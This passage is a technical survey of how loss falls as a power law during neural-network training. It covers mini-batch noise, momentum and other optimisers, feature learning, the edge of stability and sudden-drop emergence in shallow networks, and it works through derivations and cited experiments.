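This is good evidence that the formula describes how step sizes affect the loss of real language models. It is weaker evidence about curvature, because the exponents came from loss curves rather than from measured spectra. Li and colleagues point out that integrating their formula by parts gives nearly the same expression as the multi-power law, which other researchers had fitted to language-model training without assuming anything about eigenvalues.

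Language models use cross-entropy, for which the noise is not proportional to the loss. *Exact Dynamics of Multi-class Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Collins-Woodfin and Seroussi, 2026) derives equations for one-pass training with a broad class of losses, on inputs from a mixture of Gaussians. In these equations, the noise depends on the squared slope of the loss instead of the squared prediction error, and the average second derivative of the loss multiplies the decay rates. For logistic regression, both the squared slope and the average second derivative change during training, so the modes do not decay at constant rates.

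### Repeated passes over the same data

*Stochastic Optimization Under Power-Law Spectra*, from September 2026, concerns repeated passes over a fixed dataset without label noise. Each update uses one example after rescaling its input to length 1, so a step size of η = 1 fits that example exactly. The Hessian has d eigenvalues, and the share of them below λ approaches Qλ^h near zero, with h between 0 and 1. (The paper uses β for h.) If the starting error is equally large in every direction on average, and each update draws its example at random, then after n passes

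squared parameter error ∝ n^(−h)

training loss ∝ n^(−(h+1))

In the paper, "test loss" means the squared parameter error, which is the expected loss on new inputs with the same variance in every direction. The training loss weights the squared error in each mode by its eigenvalue. The modes that remain after n passes have eigenvalues of order 1/(ηn), so the weighting adds 1 to the exponent. The loss on new examples from the training distribution would have similar weights, so h + 1 is the exponent to compare with an ordinary one-pass loss curve.

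The choice of quantity affects the paper's suggestion that slopes of 0.07 to 0.15 in practice could come from an NTK with h = 1/(D+1), where D is the input dimension. With that h, however, the loss on data from the training distribution would fall with an exponent above 1. The value 1/(D+1) is also the loss exponent that Velikanov and Yarotsky derive for a target with a sharp boundary, so that exponent depends on the target as well as on the eigenvalues.

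The squared parameter error has the same exponent and leading constant as in full-batch training. The training loss also has the same exponent, but it is larger by a factor of 2/(2 − η), which is the factor 1/(1 − u) with u = η/2. The paper concludes that the data, not the algorithm, determine the rate. This is true here because the starting error is the same size in every direction, which makes the problem signal-dominated. The conclusion fails when β > 2α, because noise then changes the exponent.

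The proof also requires a condition on the fourth moments of the inputs, which rules out extreme values along the shallow directions. The power law lasts for about d^(1/h) passes before the decay becomes exponential. For square Gaussian data, with as many examples as dimensions, h = ½, so with d = 256 the power law would end after about 65,000 passes.

For such data with η = 1, the paper also calculates how the order of the examples affects the loss. Compared with independent random draws, shuffling once and repeating the same order in every pass divides the squared parameter error by √2 and the training loss by 2√2. With both methods, these quantities fall as n^(−1/2) and n^(−3/2), so shuffling once needs half as many passes to reach the same values. Independent draws miss about 37% of the examples in each pass, which probably explains part of the difference. The comparison doesn't apply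 to one-pass training.

The theory closely matched experiments on image features from a ResNet-50 and on text embeddings of Wikipedia passages, with fitted values of h between 0.45 and 0.47. These values may have little to do with images or text, because the experiments randomly projected 512 examples to 512 dimensions, and square random matrices typically have h = ½ near zero even when their larger eigenvalues are very uneven.

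In the test closest to a language model, the researchers froze all of a tiny transformer except the last linear layer, which they trained to predict the next token with squared loss. The Hessian is then the covariance of the frozen features. Its spectrum fitted a power law that started from a positive eigenvalue λ_0 instead of zero, which adds a factor of exp(−2ηλ_0 n) to the predicted curves. After about 1,000 steps, the predictions agreed well with both the parameter error and the training loss. Training only the last layer makes the problem exactly quadratic, so this test checks the approximations for the spectrum and the noise but leaves out feature learning.

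## Can a different optimiser make the loss fall faster?

An optimiser can improve the constant in front of a power law or the exponent. Suppose the excess loss under gradient descent falls as t^(−0.25). An optimiser with a better constant might reach every loss in half as many steps, but a tenfold reduction in loss would still take 10,000 times as many steps. Doubling the exponent would lower that factor to 100. On noiseless quadratics, momentum with the right schedule doubles the exponent. With mini-batches, known methods usually recover only part of this gain, and there is little firm evidence that any optimiser improves the exponent for large language models.

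### Exponents without noise

Momentum adds a fraction m of the previous step to the current one:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η∇L(θ_t) + m(θ_t − θ_(t−1))

This form is also called the heavy-ball method. If the gradient stays constant, the steps grow until each matches a plain gradient step with step size η/(1 − m). This effective step size is 10η when m = 0.9.

Velikanov and Yarotsky (2022) prove that with a fixed momentum m, the late loss matches that of gradient descent with the effective step size. Momentum of 0.9 therefore reaches each late loss in about a tenth of the steps, but the exponent is still ξ. They prove better exponents for other methods, building on bounds by Nemirovskiy and Polyak (1984) and a momentum schedule by Brakhage (1987). The earlier results mostly assumed a minimum at a finite distance, which excludes problems with ξ below 1, such as MNIST. The right-hand column uses the fitted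 values for the MNIST kernel, ξ = 0.25 and α = 1.37.

| Method | Loss exponent | Increase in steps for a tenfold lower loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, constant step size | ξ | 10,000 |
| Steepest descent | ξ | 10,000 |
| Momentum, constant m | ξ | 10,000 |
| Gradient descent, scheduled step sizes | 2ξ | 100 |
| Momentum, scheduled m | 2ξ | 100 |
| Conjugate gradients | (2 + α)ξ | about 15 |

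Steepest descent chooses the step size that lowers the loss most at each step. This doesn't improve the exponent, because the step sizes end up alternating between two values. Scheduled gradient descent does improve it, but it needs some very large steps, and only later, smaller steps compensate for them. On a neural network, where the loss is not exactly quadratic, the smaller steps failed to compensate and training became unstable.

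### Why a growing memory doubles the exponent

In the momentum schedule, m approaches 1 as training goes on:

m_t ≈ 1 − (2a + 1)/t

The effective step size then grows in proportion to t, so its sum over the steps, the intrinsic time, grows in proportion to t². Replacing t with t² in the power law t^(−ξ) gives t^(−2ξ).

Gradient descent would diverge with such large steps, but momentum does not. Along a steep direction, the parameters overshoot the minimum and the gradient changes sign, so successive contributions to the momentum cancel. Gradient descent is slow along shallow directions, but there the gradient keeps the same sign for many steps, so the contributions add up and momentum lengthens the steps.

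A more exact derivation uses polynomials. After t steps, any method with a preset schedule has multiplied the error in a mode of curvature λ by P_t(λ), a polynomial of degree t with P_t(0) = 1. For gradient descent this polynomial is (1 − ηλ)^t, whose slope at zero is −ηt, so the boundary between learned and unlearned modes is near λ = 1/(ηt). Among polynomials of degree t that stay between −1 and 1 for all λ from 0 to λ_1, the steepest slope at zero has magnitude 2t²/λ_1, so the boundary can move down to about λ_1/t². The excess loss in modes below λ is proportional to λ^ξ, so it again falls as t^(−2ξ). Velikanov and Yarotsky prove that no preset schedule can guarantee a better exponent.

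The schedule requires only a rough estimate of ξ. Any a above ξ − ½ gives the exponent 2ξ, and raising a further changes only the constant. If a is too low, the exponent falls to 2a + 1.

For a problem in which the share of the starting excess loss below curvature λ is exactly λ^(1/4), with λ_1 = 1, their formulas give these step counts:

| Excess loss remaining | Gradient descent, η = 1 | Scheduled momentum |
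|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3,400 | 68 |
| 1% | 34 million | 6,800 |
| 0.1% | 340 billion | 680,000 |

Momentum needs 50 times fewer steps than gradient descent to cut the loss to 10% of its initial value, and 5,000 times fewer to cut it to 1%. This advantage is limited when the problem has finitely many modes, because the power law then ends after about 1/√λ_low steps under scheduled momentum, compared with about 1/(ηλ_low) under gradient descent, where λ_low is the smallest eigenvalue.

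Velikanov and Yarotsky also trained a ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units on MNIST, using the full batch at every step. The exponent of the loss curve was about twice as large with scheduled momentum as with the methods that used constant settings, although the problem was no longer quadratic.

### Conjugate gradients

Conjugate gradients chooses η and m at every step to minimise the loss. On a quadratic, no other method that moves only along combinations of past gradients reaches a lower loss in the same number of steps.

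The exponent can exceed 2ξ because the eigenvalues are discrete. A polynomial of degree t can have half of its roots at the t/2 largest eigenvalues, which removes those modes. The largest remaining eigenvalue is then proportional to t^(−α), and the remaining modes contribute an excess loss proportional to t^(−αξ). The other half of the roots multiplies this loss by a factor proportional to t^(−2ξ), so the final loss is proportional to t^(−(2+α)ξ).

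In practice, rounding errors shift the roots away from the eigenvalues. In a test with a million modes, α = 1.5 and ξ = 1, the loss fell with the predicted exponent of 3.5 for only about 20 steps, then with an exponent of 2. A numerically stable version kept the higher exponent to the end. Choosing the step size and momentum at every step also takes a lot of computation for a neural network, so Velikanov and Yarotsky tested only preset schedules on neural networks.

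### Why mini-batch noise spoils the acceleration

Momentum can't cancel mini-batch noise the way it cancels oscillations, because the noise in one batch is independent of the noise in the next. With the growing schedule, each noisy gradient keeps affecting the parameters for a time proportional to t. The stability limit from the noise term applies to the effective step size, which must stay below roughly 2b/Σλ_i for batches of b examples. Under this schedule the effective step size grows in proportion to t, so it eventually exceeds any such limit.

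Yarotsky and Velikanov (2024), in *SGD with memory*, show the result on artificial Gaussian data and on MNIST. With scheduled momentum, the loss fell with twice the exponent on full batches but diverged on mini-batches, and larger batches only postponed the divergence. They also prove that any stable method with constant settings has the same exponent as plain mini-batch training, even if it stores a fixed number of extra vectors summarising past gradients.

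They recover part of the acceleration by separating two roles of the gradient. It moves the parameters directly with one step size, and it feeds the momentum with another. This allows a schedule in which the effective step size grows more slowly than t but without limit. If it grows as t^c, the intrinsic time grows as t^(1+c) and the exponent becomes (1 + c)ξ. Yarotsky and Velikanov argue, without a full proof, that c can approach 1 − 1/α, so the exponent can approach

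ξ(2 − 1/α)

This applies when α > 1 and noise does not already determine the exponent. In experiments, the method stayed stable on small batches over long runs, and the loss fell faster than with plain mini-batch training.

### Dimension-adapted momentum

Ferbach, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Dimension-adapted Momentum Outscales SGD*, reach the same exponent by another route. They analyse the model with p parameters and randomly combined inputs that Paquette and colleagues used to study mini-batch noise. Their update is

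v_t = (1 − δ/(1 + t)) v_(t−1) + g_t

θ_(t+1) = θ_t − ηg_t − γ_t v_t

where g_t is the mini-batch gradient, v_t is a long-lived sum of past gradients, and δ is a constant. The question is how large γ_t can be without making the noise grow out of control.

The largest constant γ_t is proportional to 1/p. With this choice, momentum has no noticeable effect for about the first p steps. But at time t, training has reached only about t^(1/α) modes, so Ferbach and colleagues replace p with this number, which makes γ_t fall as t^(−1/α). Since v_t is a sum of roughly t gradients, γ_t v_t grows relative to a single gradient as t^(1−1/α). Yarotsky and Velikanov proposed the same growth in effective step size. Ferbach and colleagues prove the resulting loss laws for simplified differential equations and an idealised spectrum, with γ_t falling slightly faster than t^(−1/α).

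Apart from constant factors, the number of steps needed to reach the floor set by the model's size is:

| Method | Steps | α = 1.5, p = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mini-batch training, or constant m | p^α | 1,000,000 |
| γ_t proportional to 1/p | p^((α+1)/2) | 100,000 |
| γ_t proportional to t^(−1/α) | p^(α²/(2α−1)) | about 32,000 |

The gain shrinks to zero as α approaches 1. For α = 1.1, about the steepest exponent fitted to LeNet's Hessian, the loss exponent improves by only 9%. Ferbach and colleagues leave open whether any method can improve the exponent for α below 1.

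They also trained two-layer LSTMs, an older type of language model, on web text. They measured the exponent with which the best loss falls as compute grows, when model size is chosen to suit each compute budget. This exponent is related to ξ but also depends on how the loss falls with model size. With γ_t falling as t^(−κ), training diverged for κ below 0.6, gave a better exponent than plain mini-batch training for κ between 0.6 and 0.9, and gave the same exponent at κ = 1. Constant momentum also matched plain training. The theory predicts this order of outcomes.

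The best value was κ = 0.7, which would correspond to α ≈ 1.43 if κ = 1/α held for these networks. Ferbach and colleagues note that it is unclear what α means for such networks, and they did not measure it from the curvature. The experiment is therefore more direct evidence for the predicted effect of the momentum schedule than for a particular spectrum.

### Corner gradient descent

*Corner Gradient Descent* (Yarotsky, 2025) keeps the settings constant but gives the method an infinite memory. It represents each method by a closed curve in the complex plane that surrounds the eigenvalues and passes through zero. Plain gradient descent gives a circle, and constant momentum gives an ellipse. If the curve has a corner at zero with an outside angle of sπ, a mode of curvature λ takes a time proportional to λ^(−1/s) to decay. By time t, modes with curvature above about t^(−s) have decayed, so the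 loss exponent becomes sξ.

A sharper corner also makes noise last longer. The effect of one noisy step decays as t^(−(2−s/α)), which sets two limits. The total effect must be finite, so s must stay below α. The noise must also fade at least as fast as the remaining error, so sξ can't exceed 2 − s/α. Stability on full batches requires s ≤ 2 as well. Together, these conditions limit the improvement in the exponent to a factor of

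min(2, α, 2/(ξ + 1/α))

| Problem | α | ξ | Scheduled methods, 2 − 1/α | Corner methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 1/i spectrum | 1.1 | 0.25 | 1.09 | 1.1 |
| MNIST | 1.3 | 0.25 | 1.23 | 1.3 |
| Two-dimensional inputs, sharp boundary | 1.5 | 1/3 | 1.33 | 1.5 |
| Yarotsky's synthetic problem | 4 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 2 |

A computer can't store an infinite memory, but five extra vectors, each as large as the list of parameters, approximate it well over a realistic number of steps. Eventually the exponent returns to ξ. The extra arithmetic is small compared with that needed to compute a gradient on a large batch.

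In the synthetic problem, a linear model learns a function that equals 1 between 1/4 and 3/4 and 0 elsewhere. With batches of 100 and s = 1.8, the fitted exponent rose from about 0.25 to slightly below the predicted 0.45. On MNIST, with a one-hidden-layer network and s = 1.3, the exponent increased by a factor of about 1.5. If that improvement held, reducing the loss tenfold would take about 460 times as long instead of 10,000 times.

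The MNIST gain is larger than the theoretical limit of 1.3. Yarotsky points out that the limit assumes infinitely many modes, whereas in a finite problem the total noise is finite and a large enough batch can control it. At a batch size of 1,000, raising s to 1.8 lowered the loss further but did not improve the exponent much, and at a batch size of 100 training became unstable.

### Sign descent on words

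Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. Researchers use sign descent as a simpler stand-in for Adam. It moves every parameter by the same amount η at each step, in the direction that lowers the loss.

Kunstner and Bach compare sign descent with full-batch gradient descent on their linear word model. Gradient descent learns rare words slowly because their curvature is low, but word frequency has no effect on the speed of sign descent. Sign descent changes each parameter by the step size η at every step, so a parameter at distance w from its best value reaches it in about w/η steps.

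It then jumps back and forth across the minimum, with an average error that Kunstner and Bach approximate as η/2. To cover the largest distances in T steps, η must be of order 1/T. With d words in the vocabulary, the remaining oscillations add an error proportional to d/T², which becomes small only when T is well above √d. To reach a fraction ε of the starting excess loss when word frequencies follow Zipf's law, sign descent therefore needs a number of steps proportional to √d, while gradient descent needs a number proportional to d^(1−ε).

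Their formulas give the following step counts for 32,000 words. Each figure for sign descent uses the best step size for a run of that length.

| Excess loss remaining | Gradient descent | Sign descent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 38 | 50 |
| 10% | 3,750 | 200 |
| 1% | 23,000 | 690 |

Sign descent is slightly slower than gradient descent at first but reaches 1% more than 30 times faster. On web text, the number of steps for both methods grew with vocabulary size roughly as predicted.

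The advantage depends on how fast the frequencies fall. If they fall as 1/k² instead of 1/k, gradient descent needs only about 15 steps to reach 10%, while sign descent needs about 260 for 32,000 words. Sign descent has to use small steps to limit oscillations in the many parameters whose best values are close to zero.

The Hessian of this model is diagonal, so each parameter is its own mode, and rescaling individual parameters also rescales the modes. In the inner layers of a network, an eigenvector usually combines many parameters, so sign descent can't equalise the modes as directly. The analysis also leaves out mini-batch noise and momentum, which would both affect the oscillations.

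### Normalising the whole gradient

Normalised gradient descent divides the whole gradient by its length, so every step has the same length. This leaves the direction of each step unchanged, but the effective step size η/|g| grows as the gradient shrinks. Lavie and colleagues solve this case for their linear model on random combinations of inputs.

For very small steps, normalisation only changes the speed at which training moves along the path of gradient descent. Let τ be the intrinsic time along that path, so that the excess loss falls as τ^(−ξ). The rate at which the loss falls in τ equals the squared length of the gradient, and hence

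|g|² ∝ τ^(−(ξ+1))

At unit speed, covering a small interval dτ takes a time dt proportional to |g| dτ. Therefore

t ∝ ∫ τ^(−(ξ+1)/2) dτ

If ξ < 1, this integral grows as τ^((1−ξ)/2), and solving for τ gives

L(t) − L* ∝ t^(−2ξ/(1−ξ))

Exponents of 0.25 and 0.5 become 2/3 and 2, respectively. At ξ = 1, t grows only as the logarithm of τ, so the power law in τ becomes exponential decay in t. For ξ > 1, the integral converges, and the formula predicts that the loss reaches its minimum in finite time.

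Real steps have a finite length, so the acceleration ends when the effective step size reaches the stability limit. With large batches and a wide enough model, this limit is 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue. With smaller batches, noise sets a smaller limit that grows roughly in proportion to the batch size. If the model is too narrow to fit the target, the remaining error keeps the gradient from vanishing, so the effective step size levels off. In each case, training then continues much like mini-batch training with a constant step size.

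The starting step size matters when interpreting the new exponents. Lavie and colleagues compare normalised training with ordinary training at a constant step size, set to the normalised run's initial effective step size. On a fixed quadratic with full batches, ordinary gradient descent could instead use a step size of half the stability limit throughout. Until the normalised run reaches that limit, its intrinsic time would be at most twice that of gradient descent. Normalisation can therefore find a good step size automatically, but it can't sustain a better exponent than well-tuned gradient descent.

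Experiments with linearised ResNets on CIFAR-5M, a large set of small images, were consistent with both the faster initial decay and the later return to ordinary scaling. The predictions used exponents measured from the networks' kernels and targets.

### Do real optimisers differ in exponent?

Volkova and colleagues compared five optimisers in more than 250 runs on language models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The runs covered two model families and used 30 to 200 training tokens per parameter. One optimiser was AdamW, which is Adam with a separate weight-decay term. Shampoo and SOAP use matrices of gradient statistics to approximate curvature. Muon and Scion replace each layer's update with a nearby matrix whose nonzero singular values are all equal.

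They first fitted a separate law for each optimiser,

L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens and E is the loss floor. The exponent b describes how the final loss changes between runs of different lengths, so it need not equal ξ.

| Optimiser | Exponent b | Floor E |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 0.38 ± 0.04 | 2.11 ± 0.03 |
| Muon | 0.27 ± 0.03 | 1.90 ± 0.01 |
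| Scion | 0.24 ± 0.05 | 1.80 ± 0.11 |
| Shampoo | 0.27 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.07 |
| SOAP | 0.26 ± 0.08 | 2.00 ± 0.23 |

Taken literally, the fits give AdamW the best exponent and the worst floor. But if the floor, E, is the uncertainty inherent in the text, it should be the same for every optimiser. In these fits, a change in one parameter offsets a change in another. For a model with 500 million parameters trained on 100 billion tokens, the five laws predict losses between about 2.40 and 2.46, although their floors differ by up to 0.31. Volkova and colleagues found that removing a single run could substantially change the fitted parameters while leaving the curve almost the same.

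They therefore fit A, B, E and both exponents to AdamW alone and give every other optimiser two factors, one that rescales N and one that rescales D. This law is more stable and predicts larger runs better. It assumes that optimisers differ only in their constants. The exponents may also differ, but separate fits can't measure the differences reliably.

In *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum*, Ferbach, Paquette and colleagues (2026) look for a difference between optimisers by comparing how much compute they need as models grow. Their optimiser, ADANA, combines dimension-adapted momentum with Adam's rescaling. It lengthens the memory in proportion to t and multiplies the averaged gradient by t^(1−κ). They trained transformers with 45 million to 2.6 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter.

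AdamW needed up to 1.4 times as much computation as ADANA to reach the same loss. ADANA's advantage grew with model size at κ = 0.85 but shrank at κ = 0.75. Muon's advantage also shrank with model size. Setting κ = 0, which removes the damping, made training unstable, as the theory of noisy momentum predicts. Without the direct gradient term, ADANA performed worse than AdamW.

ADANA's advantage grows with scale, which could reflect a better exponent, but the growth is small. Computation increased about 250-fold between the models with 186 million and 2.6 billion parameters. Even if ADANA's saving in computation had grown from nothing to a factor of 1.4 over that range, the exponent relating excess loss to computation would be only about 6% larger. ADANA also reduces weight decay during training, and that change alone improved some other optimisers by about 10%, so momentum may not account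 for the whole gain.

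## What if the spectrum changes during training?

The power-law derivation assumes that the eigenvalues stay fixed and that error never passes from one mode to another. Real networks learn features, which changes both the eigenvalues and how the error is distributed across the eigenvectors. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) write in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* that a theory with a fixed kernel can't describe feature learning, which many researchers credit for the success of neural networks.

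For squared loss and very small steps, the errors on the training examples obey

d(f_t − y)/dt = −K_t (f_t − y)

where K_t is the NTK matrix at time t. The effect on the loss curve depends on how K_t changes. If every eigenvalue grows by the same factor m(t), the modes stay separate and the loss follows its old curve at a different speed. If small eigenvalues grow by a different factor from large ones, α can change. If the eigenvectors turn, error moves between modes, which can change β.

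### How fast does the kernel change?

*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) measured the kernel of a ResNet-20 during training on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The kernel changed rapidly for two or three passes through the data, then slowly and at a steady rate. The slowdown also appeared at a constant step size, so the usual reductions in step size late in training did not cause it.

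They also tested how useful the changed kernel was by training the network normally up to some point, replacing it with its linearisation there, and continuing training. Linearising after three or four passes gave less than a third of the initial kernel's error, and linearising after 30 to 90 of the 200 passes matched the fully trained network. Meterez and colleagues likewise find that the linearisation of a language model stays accurate for longer when it is taken late in training.

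The kernel settles more completely in a newer measurement. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks the kernel matrix of a vision transformer on ten training points over 800 passes. Most of the change occurs in the first 50 passes, and the matrix looks the same from pass 219 to the end.

Neither measurement gives much information about the small eigenvalues. Ten points give at most ten eigenvalues per output. Fort and colleagues compare whole kernel matrices by the cosine of the angle between them, which depends on squared eigenvalues. If λ_i ∝ 1/i, the ten largest eigenvalues account for 94% of the sum of squares, so the tail could change a lot with little effect on the cosine. The cosine also doesn't depend on the kernel's overall size, and growth in size alone can change the loss exponent.

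### A solvable model of feature learning

Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, build a model in which the kernel changes but the loss exponent can still be calculated:

1. Take the modes ψ_i(x) of an infinitely wide network's initial kernel, with eigenvalues λ_i. The target is a weighted sum of these modes.
2. A random matrix A combines the modes into N features, and a vector w combines the features into the output, f = w·Aψ/N.
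3. Gradient descent trains both w and A, with the step size for A multiplied by γ. At γ = 0 the features stay fixed, and the model is the one that Paquette and colleagues used to study mini-batch noise.
4. An extra projection in the update for A keeps the features within the span of the original N. Without it, a model with a single feature could fit the whole target.

For large N and large batches, training adds a component along the target to the kernel and multiplies all the existing eigenvalues by a common factor m(t). The multiplication is what matters for the late loss.

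This growth occurs because the layers multiply each other. A network with output abx has curvature a² + b² at x = 1. Moving both parameters from 1 to 3 raises the output there from 1 to 9 and the curvature from 2 to 18, so any remaining error shrinks nine times as fast.

Write ξ_0 = (β − 1)/α for the loss exponent with a fixed kernel and ξ for the new one. Up to constants, the growth factor is

m(t) = 1 + γ ∫ B(s) ds (from 0 to t)

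where B(s) is the overlap between the target and the error that remains at time s. It falls with the same exponent as the loss, as s^(−ξ). If ξ < 1, the integral grows as t^(1−ξ). Adding up m(t) over training then gives an effective training time

τ ∝ t^(2−ξ)

The loss is still proportional to τ^(−ξ_0), because only the speed has changed. Its exponent in t is therefore ξ_0(2 − ξ), which must equal ξ. Solving for ξ gives

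ξ = 2ξ_0/(1 + ξ_0), for ξ_0 < 1

If ξ_0 > 1, the integral converges and m(t) levels off. Feature learning then speeds up training by a constant factor but leaves the exponent at ξ_0.

| ξ_0, fixed kernel | ξ, feature learning | Time factor for a tenfold lower loss, fixed kernel | Time factor, feature learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 10^10 | about 320,000 |
| 0.25 | 0.4 | 10,000 | about 320 |
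| 0.5 | 0.67 | 100 | 32 |
| 2 | 2 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Bordelon and colleagues also reach the formula by calculating the kernel's growth from the fixed-kernel loss, using that growth to correct the loss, and repeating with the corrected loss. For ξ_0 = 0.25, the successive exponents are 0.25, 0.438, 0.391 and 0.402, which converge to 0.4.

The dividing line at ξ_0 = 1 is also where the distance from the starting point to the minimum becomes infinite. When ξ_0 is below 1, the weights have to keep growing to fit the target, and the kernel grows with them, whereas above 1 the weights settle at a finite size. In simulations of an ordinary two-layer linear network, without the projection, the squared length of w showed this pattern, and the loss followed the predicted exponents.

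A small γ delays the improvement. The growth becomes noticeable when γt^(1−ξ_0) is about 1. For ξ_0 = 0.25 and γ = 0.001, this happens at t ≈ 10,000, in units where λ_1 = 1. Bordelon and colleagues estimate this time as γ^(−1/(1−ξ)), which gives 100,000 because it applies the late growth rate from the start.

Feature learning doesn't lower the minimum loss set by the model's size, because the features stay within their original span. The gain is therefore smaller when a fixed compute budget is split optimally between model size and training time. With α = 1.37 and ξ_0 = 0.25, the exponent relating loss to compute rises only from 0.14 to 0.18.

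Multiplying every eigenvalue by the common factor m(t) leaves the capacity exponent α unchanged. Two networks could start training with the same power-law spectrum, finish with spectra that differ only in scale, and still have different loss exponents.

### Do real networks follow the formula?

Bordelon and colleagues first trained four-layer networks on points on a circle, where the modes are waves and the researchers can set ξ_0 directly. If the target's wave of frequency k has amplitude k^(−q), a ReLU network has ξ_0 = q − ½, and squaring the ReLU halves ξ_0. The formula closely matched the loss curves for a range of targets and activations. When ξ_0 was above 1, feature learning left the slope unchanged.

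They measured ξ_0 from the initial kernel and trained convolutional networks on large synthetic versions of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 image datasets, so no example had to repeat. For MNIST, ξ_0 was 0.3, and the loss followed the predicted exponent of 0.46. For CIFAR-10, ξ_0 was about 0.075, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.14. The loss followed this exponent at first but later fell faster, especially with strong feature learning. This may be because real networks can build features outside the span of the initial ones.

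They also trained a four-layer transformer on web text. At least early in training, its loss exponent was roughly twice as large with strong feature learning as with almost none. This is weaker evidence because they fitted the baseline exponent to the loss curve of the run with almost no feature learning instead of measuring a spectrum. They also trained with cross-entropy, which the theory does not cover, and used the first correction, ξ_0(2 − ξ_0), instead of the final formula.

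### Why does the largest eigenvalue stop at 2/η?

The calculation above treats time as continuous, so nothing in it stops the eigenvalues from growing. With a finite step size η, the growth usually stops at the edge of stability, where the largest eigenvalue, or sharpness, hovers around 2/η.

Cohen and colleagues call the rise to this level progressive sharpening. When they trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 with steps small enough to avoid instability, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. The initial sharpness would allow a step size of 0.32, but staying stable throughout training requires one below 0.0009. Sharpening was weaker in wide or shallow networks and on easy tasks.

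The sharpness does not always rise during training. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), it rises only if it would settle above its starting value and the effective step size is small enough to let it rise. *The Origin of Edge of Stability* (2026) describes how the sharpness can first fall and then climb back to 2/η if the step size is too large for the initial curvature.

Sharpness also rises in large language models. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* uses a proxy for sharpness that takes little compute, and applies it to saved checkpoints of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The proxy falls quickly at first, then rises through the rest of pre-training and the mid-training stage that follows.

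Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the parameters jump back and forth along the steepest direction in ever larger steps. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, use the third derivatives of the loss to explain why training usually doesn't diverge. A small example shows the effect:

L(x, y) = ½yx²

The curvature along x is y, and the slope in the y direction is ½x², which is positive on both sides of x = 0, so every jump along x lowers y. With η = 0.01 and x = ±10, y falls by 0.5 per step. Once y is below 2/η = 200, the jumps start to shrink. In a network, progressive sharpening then raises the curvature again, and the cycle repeats.

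The parameters, averaged over the jumps, follow the smooth path that very small gradient steps would take if any part of a step that would raise the sharpness above 2/η were removed. The loss falls steadily along this path, but the jumps add to the measured loss and make it uneven. Cohen, Damian and colleagues derived the path informally, but it accurately predicted the smoothed loss curves of several types of network.

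### What is left of the derivation?

On a fixed quadratic, the error in the steepest modes vanishes early, but at the edge of stability it never does in the steepest mode. If σ² is its average squared displacement, it adds about

½·(2/η)·σ² = σ²/η

to the loss. The power law can still describe the loss along the averaged path, provided that the small eigenvalues and their shares of the error stay roughly fixed.

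Halving the step size η would test whether the whole spectrum rescales or only its largest eigenvalues do. The largest eigenvalue would settle at twice its previous level. If the small eigenvalues doubled as well, every ηλ_i would be unchanged, and the loss would fall by the same amount per step. If the small eigenvalues stayed the same, progress along their directions would take twice as many steps. Measuring sharpness, the largest eigenvalue, can't separate the two cases because it doubles in both.

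The edge of stability also limits the gain in the model of Bordelon and colleagues. If the sharpness starts at 1% of 2/η and all the eigenvalues grow together, they can grow only 100-fold before the sharpness reaches 2/η. For ξ_0 = 0.25 the growth factor rises as t^0.6, so this takes about 2,200 times as long as the growth took to set in. If feature learning helped only through this common growth, the exponent would then return from 0.4 to 0.25. To keep the better exponent, the small eigenvalues would have to grow relative to the largest, or the error would have to move into steeper modes.

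Some evidence suggests that the leading eigenvectors turn toward the target during training. Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, measured the share of the target along each kernel eigenvector. They trained a fully connected network and a vision transformer on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes. Among runs that reached similar training losses, those with larger step sizes ended with more of the target along the leading eigenvectors.

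Most of the turning happened while the sharpness was falling. In the transformer, the sharpness fell during three periods, each followed by a period in which it rose. A measure of overall alignment between kernel and target increased by 0.0211 in total while the sharpness was falling and decreased by 0.0100 while it was rising.

For a two-layer linear network, Jiang and colleagues show why. After a short time, its kernel and output are approximately

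K = c²XᵀX + vvᵀ, f = cv

where X holds the inputs, c is the size of the second layer and v is a vector that increasingly points along the target. Suppose the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX is 1, c = 2 and v has length ½. The two terms of K then have largest eigenvalues 4 and ¼. If c falls to 1 and the length of v rises to 1, the output has the same size, but both eigenvalues are 1. The sharpness has fallen from at least 4 to at most 2, and the term along the target now makes up much more of the kernel.

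This evidence concerns the head of the spectrum, since Jiang and colleagues plot only the 20 leading eigenvectors. They also measure the target rather than the remaining error. The late loss exponent would change only if the remaining error were spread differently over thousands of small eigenvalues.

### A power law made of sudden drops

A network can also produce a power-law loss curve when no fixed set of modes decays exponentially. In Ren, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks*, the target is a sum of P features,

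f*(x) = Σ a_p σ(v_p·x), with a_p ∝ p^(−b)

The directions v_p are perpendicular to one another, and the weights a_p fall as a power of rank. (The paper writes β for b.) The inputs have equal variance in every direction, so their covariance has no power law. A second two-layer network learns this target in one pass over random examples.

The activation σ has no linear or quadratic part, so a randomly initialised unit receives almost no signal about which way to turn. Let q be the squared cosine of the angle between a unit and its feature. For one choice of σ, while q is small,

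dq/dt ≈ 8a_p q², so q(t) ≈ 1/(1/q_0 − 8a_p t)

where q_0 is the starting value. The rate depends on q², so growth is very slow at first and then abrupt. Starting from q_0 = 0.001, q reaches only 0.002 halfway to the critical time T_p = 1/(8a_p q_0). It reaches 0.01 at 90% of T_p and 0.1 at 99%. The unit then locks onto the feature, and the loss drops by about a_p²/2.

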